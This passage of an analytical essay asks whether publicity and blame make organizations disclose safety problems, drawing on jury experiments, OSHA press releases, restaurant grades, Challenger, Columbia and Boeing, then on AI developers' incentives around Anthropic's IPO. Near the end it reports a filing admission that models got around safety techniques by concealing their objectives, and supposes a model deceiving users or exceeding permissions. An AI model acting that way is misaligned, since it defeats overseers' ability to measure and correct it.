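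In every version of his first experiment, a carmaker chose not to spend $40 million on a safer electrical system that would have prevented ten deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had corrected the fault in later models. Each participant read one version, then decided whether the company should also pay punitive damages, and how much. A follow-up experiment varied the company's analysis further.

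| What the company had done | Participants who favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it believed the risk was not significant | 85 percent | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as federal regulators did | No fewer | $10 million |
| Follow-up: a staff engineer's analysis that the company did not use | 89 percent | $3 million |
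| Follow-up: an analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76 percent | $1 million |

A company that had not analyzed the risk was therefore nearly as likely to be punished as one that had, but it could expect to pay less. The most careful analysis brought the largest award. Viscusi's explanation is that participants started from the company's own figure for the value of a life and felt they had to exceed it to send a message.

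The last row of the table weakens the case for staying ignorant of risks. When participants learned that the company's earlier analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, fewer favored punishment than in the version without an analysis. The median award was the same, and another measure of the average award was lower, at $2.1 million compared with $3 million. Instructions from a judge may help less than such an explanation from the company. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) describes a separate experiment in which mock jurors could not or would not follow model instructions meant to make them weigh costs against benefits.

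MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted Viscusi's results but questioned their cause. Viscusi had blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an accident that it had been easy to foresee. MacCoun answered that every participant had read about the same accident, and that nothing showed that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. They may have believed that letting people die is worse after calculating the cost of saving them, which is a moral judgment, not an error. This would resemble the distinction between willful disregard and an honest mistake. Viscusi's participants also answered individually, whereas real jurors hear from both sides and discuss the case together.

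*Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) nevertheless suggests that the verdicts had lasting effects at GM, and that the company had stopped doing detailed safety studies because juries had punished it for them. GM's 315-page internal report on its faulty ignition switches mentions no systematic study of the switches' safety. GM had told its staff to avoid certain words, including "defect". Employees described a "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and a "GM salute", in which they crossed their arms and pointed at each other.

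That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Viscusi infers the motive mainly from the order of events and the absence of studies in GM's files. People also avoid responsibility in companies that no jury has punished, and a company that wanted to save money on recalls would have reason to discourage talk of defects anyway. The vocabulary rule is stronger evidence, because avoiding a word does not save money on parts. The rule makes sense mainly as a precaution against outsiders reading the documents later.

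### Having to explain a decision

People who expect to answer for a decision sometimes think harder instead of hiding things. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that this benefit depends on specific conditions. People examine their own reasoning more critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they do not know what their audience thinks, and if they regard that audience as well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask. Finally, it helps if the audience cares how they reached the decision and not only how it turned out.

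In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock said most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. People who know what their audience wants tend to move toward its view. People who have already committed to a position become more rigid, because they put most of their effort into working out why they are right and their critics are wrong.

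The argument over the Challenger launch met few of the favorable conditions. Thiokol's managers knew which answer NASA's officials preferred. Mulloy and Reinartz had already taken sides when McDonald brought up a board of inquiry. By Tetlock's account, reminding people at that stage that they may have to answer for a decision is more likely to make them defend their position than reconsider it. McDonald's reminder might have worked better a week earlier, before anyone had taken sides. Tetlock also warns against simply extrapolating from the laboratory, where researchers control who answers to whom.

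An audience also influences which evidence people consider respectable. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff at an advertising agency, found that managers who had to justify their answers sometimes emphasized what the people they answered to would find acceptable over what was most accurate. For the creative department, that meant empathy and personal judgment, and for the research department it meant numbers. Boisjoly lacked the kind of evidence his audience accepted, because NASA expected numerical arguments and he had only photographs of soot and a sense that the risk had risen.

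Organizations can judge people by their results or by how they made their decisions. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares the two approaches for intelligence analysts. Judging by results can lead people to hoard information or manipulate the score. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, for example, changed the timing of shipments because their bonuses depended on earnings growing each year. Judging by procedure avoids punishing people for bad luck, but the procedure can become an empty ritual used to deflect outside questions. NASA's launch waivers for the booster joints were close to such a ritual, since the managers had followed the rules and the joint was still dangerous.

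Tetlock and Mellers argue that when people are judged by results, a dissenter whom colleagues dismiss as difficult can hope to be vindicated later, and an organization can promise to make up for the damage to that person's career. Boisjoly was right about the O-rings, but Thiokol did not compensate him in this way. Accountability is also not a reliable check on self-interest. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither education nor accountability reduced the effect of people's own interests on their judgments of moral character.

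### Making it safer to report

If fear of blame suppresses warnings, reducing that fear should bring out more of them. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, found evidence of this in the 1990s when she compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Units with more supportive nurse managers had higher rates of detected errors, the opposite of what she had expected, and the highest rate was roughly ten times the lowest. A second researcher, who did not know these figures, then observed the units and found that people spoke openly about mistakes in some and were afraid to in others. The more open units tended to have more detected errors.

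Edmondson concluded that the better teams probably had higher error counts because they were more willing to report mistakes, not because they made more. Her sample was only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made. But if she was right, a hospital that punished units for high error counts would have punished the honest ones and taught the others to stay quiet. Similarly, a company that publishes many faults in its product looks worse than a rival that publishes none, and punishing it for those faults would discourage companies from disclosing them.

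Aviation has tried to solve this problem by limiting punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach to the airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting program. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA had been running this system for a decade when it failed to pass on the warning about Challenger.

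Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported the event within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has not been found in violation during the previous five years.

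These rules reduce D but do little to reduce L. A pilot who reports a mistake risks less than before, and gives up that protection by keeping quiet. Because the waiver excludes deliberate violations, it offers little to someone who wants to take a risk and confess afterward. The system has received well over a million reports, so many people evidently trust it. But the reports are voluntary, so their number doesn't measure how often mistakes occur, and flying has become safer for many other reasons.

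Unlike a pilot's anonymous report, a hospital's admission of error to a patient gives that patient grounds to sue. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors systematically in 2001. They investigated complaints, told patients what had gone wrong, and offered an apology and compensation when they judged that the care had been unreasonable, but defended care they judged reasonable. A 2010 paper by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the periods before and after the change. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75. The hospitals also settled claims faster and spent less on them.

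The comparison had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so disclosure may not have caused the whole decline. Still, admitting errors did not bring the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers often feared. People who hide a warning because they overestimate D could therefore be acting against their own interests. But hospitals deal with injured patients one at a time and can apologize in private, which a company facing a national scandal cannot do.

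### Lucas and Rogers on public inquiries

Lucas, Marshall's director, thought the Challenger investigation would encourage concealment. He called the decision to hold it in public "clearly a gross error". He argued in *The Recovery* that an internal investigation would have discovered as much without making people "more inclined to protect their own tail". His colleague Bill Sneed thought NASA should have tried to understand and correct what went wrong "rather than almost put the people on trial".

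Research on blame gives Lucas's worry some support, but he had obvious reasons to prefer a private investigation. He was probably right that NASA could have found the technical cause by itself, since Marshall's employees did much of that work, including 300 tests on 20 versions of the joint. It is less clear that NASA would have disclosed the overruled warning. Its investigation of the 1967 launch pad fire had kept largely to technical questions and ignored the organization's part in the accident. In 1986, the engineers' recommendation came out only because McDonald testified about it to an independent commission. Marshall's managers had also withheld the dispute from Aldrich before there was any inquiry, so they cannot have learned to do so from a public investigation.

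Rogers wanted openness without punishment. He told reporters that "full disclosure has advantages over indictments" and that the aim was to prevent another such accident. Aviation offers pilots a similar bargain, but Rogers could not offer it in full. He could refrain from recommending charges, but he could not stop the public from thinking less of the people who testified. He added to their disgrace by saying that Marshall's staff had lacked "common sense" and had "almost covered up" the joint's problems. The aviation system protects a pilot's reputation by removing the name from the report. Removing Mulloy's name would not have concealed his identity, because his job alone identified him as the man responsible for the boosters.

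## Does publicity about safety failures make organizations safer?

Rogers hoped that full disclosure would prevent another accident like Challenger. The best evidence on whether publicity prevents accidents comes from much smaller failures. Thousands of factories, building sites and restaurants break safety rules every year, so researchers can compare those exposed to publicity with similar ones that were not. NASA and Boeing have too few accidents for such comparisons, but their records show whether they kept the promises they made after a disaster.

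### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace-safety rules in 29 US states. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The average inspection led to about $4,600 in penalties, and the policy covered roughly the worst 1 percent. Two regions had already been doing this for years. In one of them, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day. While he ran OSHA, David Michaels called the policy "regulation by shaming".

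The economist Matthew Johnson tested how OSHA's press releases about large penalties affected other employers in the area. Workplaces with large penalties differ from the rest, so he compared cases just above and just below the cutoff for a press release. A site that owes $41,000 is much like one that owes $39,000, but it is more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties below it. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson concluded that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have. His 2017 draft estimated 40 or more inspections, so such conversions are rough.

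The draft sets out the method in detail. Its basic equation is

Y = α + γD + f(P − c) + ε

where Y is the number of violations that inspectors later found at another workplace in the same sector within 5 kilometers. P is the penalty at the first workplace, and c is the cutoff. D is 1 if the penalty reached the cutoff and 0 if it did not. The function f allows for a gradual effect of the penalty's size, α is a constant, and ε covers everything else. That leaves γ to measure the sudden change at the cutoff.

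Johnson estimated γ at −0.45, or about half a violation fewer per inspection. But OSHA applied its rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff made a press release only 26 percentage points more likely. The effect of an actual press release is therefore −0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations. Workplaces near sites below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so this was a 73 percent drop. Violations OSHA classed as willful or repeated also became rarer, which suggests that publicity deterred some managers who knew they were breaking the rules.

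Several checks support the result. When Johnson replaced the real cutoff with arbitrary ones, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, the $40,000 cutoff made a difference only in the two regions that already used it. The improvement appeared immediately, lasted for the 36 months he tracked, and reached workplaces up to 50 kilometers away, but only those in the same sector. Press releases might also have changed which workplaces drew complaints and therefore inspections, so he repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the estimate barely changed.

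The evidence on injuries is weaker. Over the next three years, areas around sites just above the cutoff averaged 0.13 fewer inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalization of at least three workers. That is 47 percent of the comparison areas' average of just under 0.3. If press releases were only 26 percentage points more likely above the cutoff and caused the whole difference, each one would have had to prevent about 0.5 of these accidents. That is more than the comparison areas had on average, so the true effect is probably smaller.

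Johnson thinks that employers improved safety because they feared a costly response from their workers. Compliance improved where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, but not where unions were weak. Violations that the press release had not mentioned fell at least as much as those it had, so employers did not seem to be guessing which rules OSHA would enforce next. The union result is only suggestive, because strongly unionized areas differ from others in many ways, but it fits the pattern in share prices, where companies lost most after harming people who could take their money or labor elsewhere. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the policy.

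### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

On three evenings in November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, starting in January 1998. Cities within the county could adopt the rule later or not at all.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection results, sales-tax records and hospital data to study restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterward, an A grade brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. The cards raised hygiene scores by about 5 percent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003.

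Scores could have risen without kitchens getting cleaner, because inspectors may have become more generous once a bad grade could drive away customers. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie examined hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They found that admissions had fallen by 20 percent in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, and that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole decline.

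The hospital result persuaded many governments. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grading after it was published, and officials or commentators cited it in 61 percent of the adoption debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). But Ho and his colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found a different explanation for the decline. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California in the preceding years, and admissions were already falling from their 1994 peak when grading began.

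Southern California's other counties also had the outbreak but did not change their restaurant grading. Admissions for foodborne illness fell about 17 percent there, the same as in Los Angeles. When Ho and his colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they got a false benefit from grade cards. They also found that the statistical model had forced foodborne and other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles to follow the same trend, although the two were moving in opposite directions. Once they corrected this and used the neighboring counties for comparison, the estimated effect of grading was close to zero.

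Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had declined in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They acknowledged that the difference between Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether grading in one county could have immediately cut illness by 20 percent across the whole region. Their earlier tests had found no significant evidence of such a spillover. The hospital data therefore cannot show that the cards prevented illness, but they do not rule out a small benefit.

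Ho and his colleagues did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue. Public grades made customers care about hygiene, but without the hospital result it is harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that its grades were unreliable. Yet researchers who compared salmonella rates in New York City with those in the rest of the state credited the letter grades with reducing infections, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018).

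### Why publicity suits kitchens and factories

In both programs, inspectors from outside the business collected the information and the government published it, so managers could not hide a bad result by discouraging employees from writing it down. The inspectors worked from written standards, and a missing guardrail or a dirty counter is easy to recognize and fairly cheap to fix. The results also reached people nearby who could act on them. Diners could choose another restaurant that evening, and workers could press their employer for safer conditions.

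Publicity had an effect even when inspections were infrequent. Los Angeles restaurants were inspected about twice a year. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1 percent of workplaces in 2016, but employers still reacted to OSHA's press releases. Perhaps a story about a similar business nearby made an inspection seem more likely, or employers feared angry workers more than a fine.

Ohio applied the same idea to pollution by requiring companies to post signs wherever they discharged waste into water. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* reports that violations fell by about a third and discharges by about 8 percent. Pollution does almost no measurable damage to a company's reputation among investors, so publicity can apparently change a plant's behavior even when the company's share price would not fall.

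An internal safety warning is harder to expose than any of these faults. Thiokol's engineers were warning about the probability that a seal would fail in weather nobody had tested it in, and an inspector could not have determined that by examining the joint. The researchers also didn't measure whether managers paid more attention to employees' concerns. NASA's record after 1986 is more relevant to that question, because the public knew that its managers had overruled engineers.

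### What NASA fixed after Challenger

NASA did not launch another shuttle for 32 months. By then, the field joint had a metal lip that kept it from opening under pressure, a third O-ring, and heaters for cold weather. NASA had also created a safety office at headquarters, whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. It had moved control of the shuttle program from Houston to headquarters to make it harder for managers at one center to keep a problem from the people in charge.

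None of the new field joints failed in the 110 launches that followed, up to the shuttle's retirement in 2011. The wider reforms lasted less well, and NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. When Columbia returned to Earth 16 days later, hot gas entered through the damage and the shuttle broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) placed as much weight on NASA's history and culture as on the foam.

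NASA's engineers had treated the foam much as their predecessors had treated the O-rings. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but after the early ones did no serious harm, engineers came to see them as a maintenance problem, another case of the normalization of deviance. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights for which NASA had visible evidence. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the incident as less serious than earlier ones and allowed until after the next flight for corrective action, then extended the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

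The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no trail of increasingly worried memos about the foam like the one engineers had left about the O-rings, so managers had no warning comparable to Boisjoly's to overrule before the launch. The serious warnings came while Columbia was in orbit. Engineers at several NASA centers saw film of the strike the day after launch and began to study it without waiting for orders. Some at Kennedy Space Center asked the Defense Department for images of the wing. Program managers canceled the request and apologized to the department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels".

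A Houston team assessing the damage also wanted images. Managers asked the team to show a "mandatory need" for them but did not explain how. Without the images, the engineers could not prove that the wing was in danger. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof in 1986. The team omitted a slide about better images from its presentation. A manager then condensed the team's findings into an oral briefing and dropped the uncertainties.

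Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, repeatedly described foam as a repair problem between flights rather than a safety problem in flight. NASA had also assigned her to manage preparations for the next shuttle launch, which a long investigation could have delayed. When reporters later asked engineers at another center why they had not taken their worries to the program's managers, the engineers answered that people "need to stick to their expertise".

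### How the reforms came undone

The Columbia board concluded that management decisions had undone NASA's post-Challenger changes over time. Governments cut the agency's budget, and NASA handed more work to contractors while reducing the staff who oversaw them. It also cut its own safety staff, assuming that contractors would take over some of their duties. Those who remained depended on the shuttle program they were supposed to check, and one person held three safety jobs. NASA still had no systematic way of spotting trends, and it took surprisingly long to assemble the data when the board asked for it.

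The reforms themselves had encouraged complacency, because NASA had changed so much after Challenger that people assumed the system was now safe. The 87 missions since then without a major accident seemed to confirm this, but they were weak evidence. Two losses in the first 113 flights imply an average risk of about 1 in 57 per flight. Even if the risk had stayed at that level throughout, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been (56/57)^87, or about 21 percent. NASA could therefore have had this record without any improvement in the shuttle's overall safety, although the repaired joint had removed one serious danger.

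The board's account of the parallels closely follows Vaughan's ideas. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the chapter's agreement with her book is not independent confirmation. But the canceled request for images and the cuts in safety staff do not depend on her interpretation, and Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, also saw "echoes" of Challenger.

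NASA kept one reform from after Challenger, its procedures for setting up an independent accident board, and used them within two hours of losing contact with Columbia. The board praised NASA for informing the public promptly and openly. NASA had learned to be open about an accident, but its managers had still not acted on engineers' warnings during the flight.

The joint probably stayed fixed because a metal lip works whether or not anyone remembers why it is there. Engineers could also test it before NASA flew again. But an independent safety office needs money every year, and each safe flight makes that money look easier to cut. Most of the Marshall managers involved left after Challenger, but that was not enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that retirements and resignations alone would not solve NASA's problems. It also wrote, in introducing its recommendations, that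 it expected people inside NASA to resist them.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Five months of publicity about the first Boeing 737 MAX crash did not prevent a second. The first, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157. In both, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots knew too little about the system to respond in time. Boeing was still working on a fix when the second plane crashed. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide, and US airlines could not fly it again until late 2020.

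Two of Boeing's technical pilots learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA believed, and prosecutors said they concealed this from the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), an opinion from the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts the case that followed. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to postpone the prosecution. Boeing accepted responsibility for its employees' deception and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which most was compensation to airlines and $243.6 million was a criminal fine.

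The record does not show that the two pilots expected anyone to die. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other. Boeing employees withheld information from a regulator, whereas Thiokol managers rejected an explicit recommendation not to launch. Still, after 346 deaths and a worldwide grounding, Boeing had strong reason to fear another public failure.

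On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel during a repair and reinstalled it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and there was no record of the removal. The blowout came two days before the three-year term of the 2021 agreement was due to end. It was unrelated to MCAS, which Boeing had redesigned. Like NASA, Boeing had corrected the well-known fault without making its other work reliable.

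In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. The finding was about fraud prevention rather than the missing bolts, but it showed that Boeing had not made changes it promised after the crashes. The department could then have put Boeing on trial, but a year later, after a judge had rejected a proposed guilty plea, it offered the company another deal and asked the court to drop the charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the deal required Boeing to spend an additional $1.1 billion on fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality.

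Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, though he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep passengers safe (Insurance Journal, 2026). Victims' families appealed, and on March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled against them, finding that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court declined in May to rehear the case. The courts never decided whether the deal would make Boeing's planes safer.

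The department can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, but it had a similar power under the old one and used it to negotiate again. Shareholders also failed to hold individuals liable. A Delaware court dismissed their suit against current and former directors and officers over the problems that led to the door-plug failure, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

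### Who checks afterward

NASA and Boeing attract attention partly because each had a second public failure. An organization that reformed after one disaster and never had another would be easier to overlook, so the two cases cannot show how often publicity fails. They do show that much of an organization can stay the same even after an extreme disgrace. Johnson's study does not show that publicity has a permanent effect either, since he followed workplaces for three years and the Columbia disaster came 17 years after Challenger.

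Faults are easier to keep fixed when outsiders can see them. If a restaurant lets its kitchen get dirty again, the next inspector can lower the grade in the window. When NASA cut its safety staff, the shuttle looked the same and kept landing safely. At Boeing, a passenger could not see that bolts were missing behind a wall panel, and missing paperwork made the mistake hard to notice even inside the factory.

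Regular checks can make up for some of this if the inspectors are independent and know what to look for. Before the crashes, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the MAX. After the door plug blew out, the FAA capped monthly production of the plane and sent more of its own inspectors into the factory. Boeing then had to satisfy the FAA before it could speed up production, which gave its managers a reason to care about quality after the news coverage faded.

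## What does an AI company gain or lose by disclosing a safety problem?

AI developers in the United States face much less government inspection than Boeing does. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about AI and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which President Donald Trump's administration has encouraged to police themselves. A developer that finds a fault in one of its models can therefore often decide whether outsiders hear about it.

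How much an AI company loses by disclosing a safety problem, or by being caught hiding one, depends on who finds out. People can hurt a company that hid a problem by withdrawing something it needs, such as money, labor or legal permission. They are most likely to do so when the problem threatened them personally.

### Who could punish a hidden warning?

Business customers have the most obvious power to punish an AI company for hiding a safety problem. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and about 250 that brought in more than $10 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). If Anthropic hid a warning that its model Claude deceived users or exceeded its permissions, the fault could damage these customers' software and files, and they could move their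 work to OpenAI or Google. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, noted that Anthropic depends on a small number of customers and distribution channels for much of its revenue, so losing even one large customer could hurt the company.

Honesty can also win business, and Anthropic seeks business customers by emphasizing its concern for safety. But Karpoff's distinction between counterparties and third parties suggests that customers would care less about a danger to strangers than about a danger to themselves. A bank that uses a model to write software would probably keep using it even if the model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, unless the bank feared new regulation or embarrassment over its ties to the developer.

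Revenue figures do not show how customers would react if a company disclosed a safety problem. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and 47 percent from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz linked the slowdown to a period when people disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers respond quickly to quality they can see for themselves, but they may not respond the same way to a hidden danger.

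Consumers can cancel a subscription in a minute, but they know even less about safety than business customers do. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice cannot test whether it gives dangerous answers to one person in ten thousand. Like airline passengers, consumers cannot tell which company is more careful. They would probably react to a fault they could easily imagine affecting them, such as a leak of private conversations.

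Employees are often the first to hear about a fault, and some of them chose the company because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI, a commentary site, describes Coxon, an Anthropic employee who joined for that reason and later called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect under pressure from competitors. Anthropic listed the loss of key staff among the risks to its business. A researcher who discovers that managers suppressed a warning can resign or talk to a reporter, but one who owns company shares loses money if the news lowers the share price.

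Governments can cancel contracts and ban products, but they do not always use these powers to reward caution. In February 2026, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the legal fight over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

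Anthropic told investors that a dispute over how the government may use its models could seriously harm its reputation whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases or not buy at all. It also warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Anthropic had not admitted any fault, but a manager who watched the dispute could reasonably conclude that drawing attention to a model's dangers might bring political trouble.

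If one company's fault becomes public, its competitors may gain customers. But Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. This shared risk weakens each company's reason to be careful. Suppose that a developer with 30 percent of the market hides a fault, and the resulting scandal costs AI companies $100 billion in proportion to market share. The developer loses $30 billion and its rivals lose the rest, but it would have borne the entire cost of delaying its own model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants other measures to slow development to apply to the whole industry.

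People with no connection to an AI company have almost nothing to withdraw, even though a catastrophe could kill them. They can sue afterward if they survive, but the company cannot lose more than it owns. If an accident causes harm H and the company is worth V, then

largest possible loss to the company = the smaller of H and V

A company worth $2 trillion would lose at most a fifth of the cost of a $10 trillion accident. Reputational damage does not raise this limit, since lost customers also reduce the company's value, which cannot fall below zero. Insurance might not cover the rest, as Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

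According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so anyone else the company endangered would have to rely on its directors' goodwill or on other laws.

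### What changes when a company sells shares

In early June 2026, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its plans for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It published the full document on October 26 and amended it twice in November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

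Companies that sell shares to the public must tell prospective buyers what could go wrong. The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity. It also admitted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, in some cases by concealing their objectives, and that this might make it harder to measure how well they follow human intentions.

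The State of AI argues that the filing gave such warnings new legal weight. For years, talk of catastrophe had distinguished Anthropic from its competitors at little risk, but a company is legally liable for what it tells people deciding whether to buy its shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or was misleading because it omitted one. An honest mistake is not a defense for the company. For most statements after the IPO, investors must instead prove that the company deceived them deliberately or recklessly, a standard that roughly separates willful disregard from misjudgment.

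Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. If, hypothetically, a buyer later learned that the company had left a serious fault out of the filing, and the shares were worth $60 when the buyer sued, the buyer could claim up to $23 a share. Someone who had paid $111.50 on the stock exchange could also claim no more than $23 a share, because the law doesn't cover any amount paid above the offer price. At $83 each, $81.3 billion buys about 980 million shares, so the claims could total about $22.5 billion. The company could reduce this by showing that other news had caused part of the decline.

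An internal warning can matter even if the company sincerely disagreed with it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered when an opinion in a registration statement is misleading, and gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without mentioning that its lawyers had advised the opposite. By similar reasoning, a developer that told investors it believed its safeguards were adequate might have to explain why it left out its safety team's contrary advice.

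Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced such a lawsuit over a hidden security problem. In 2018 its staff discovered a flaw that had exposed private data on the social network Google+, and an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. The company did not tell the public, and said in its next quarterly report that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and shareholders sued. An appeals court let much of their case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The lawsuit made Alphabet pay for concealing the flaw, but the settlement was less than half a day's revenue, which is probably too little to deter a company of that size.

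A company that sells shares can therefore give its investors a reason to punish it for hiding a danger to strangers, though the damages go to the investors. The company can also protect itself by warning investors about every conceivable danger, which may be one reason the risk section of Anthropic's filing was so long. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

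Shareholders have little direct control over Anthropic. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders can sell or sue, but they cannot outvote the founders. They still have some influence because Anthropic will need money. It had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which was more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A company that expects to raise more capital has a reason not to be caught misleading the people who provide it.

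### A threshold that Anthropic described in two ways

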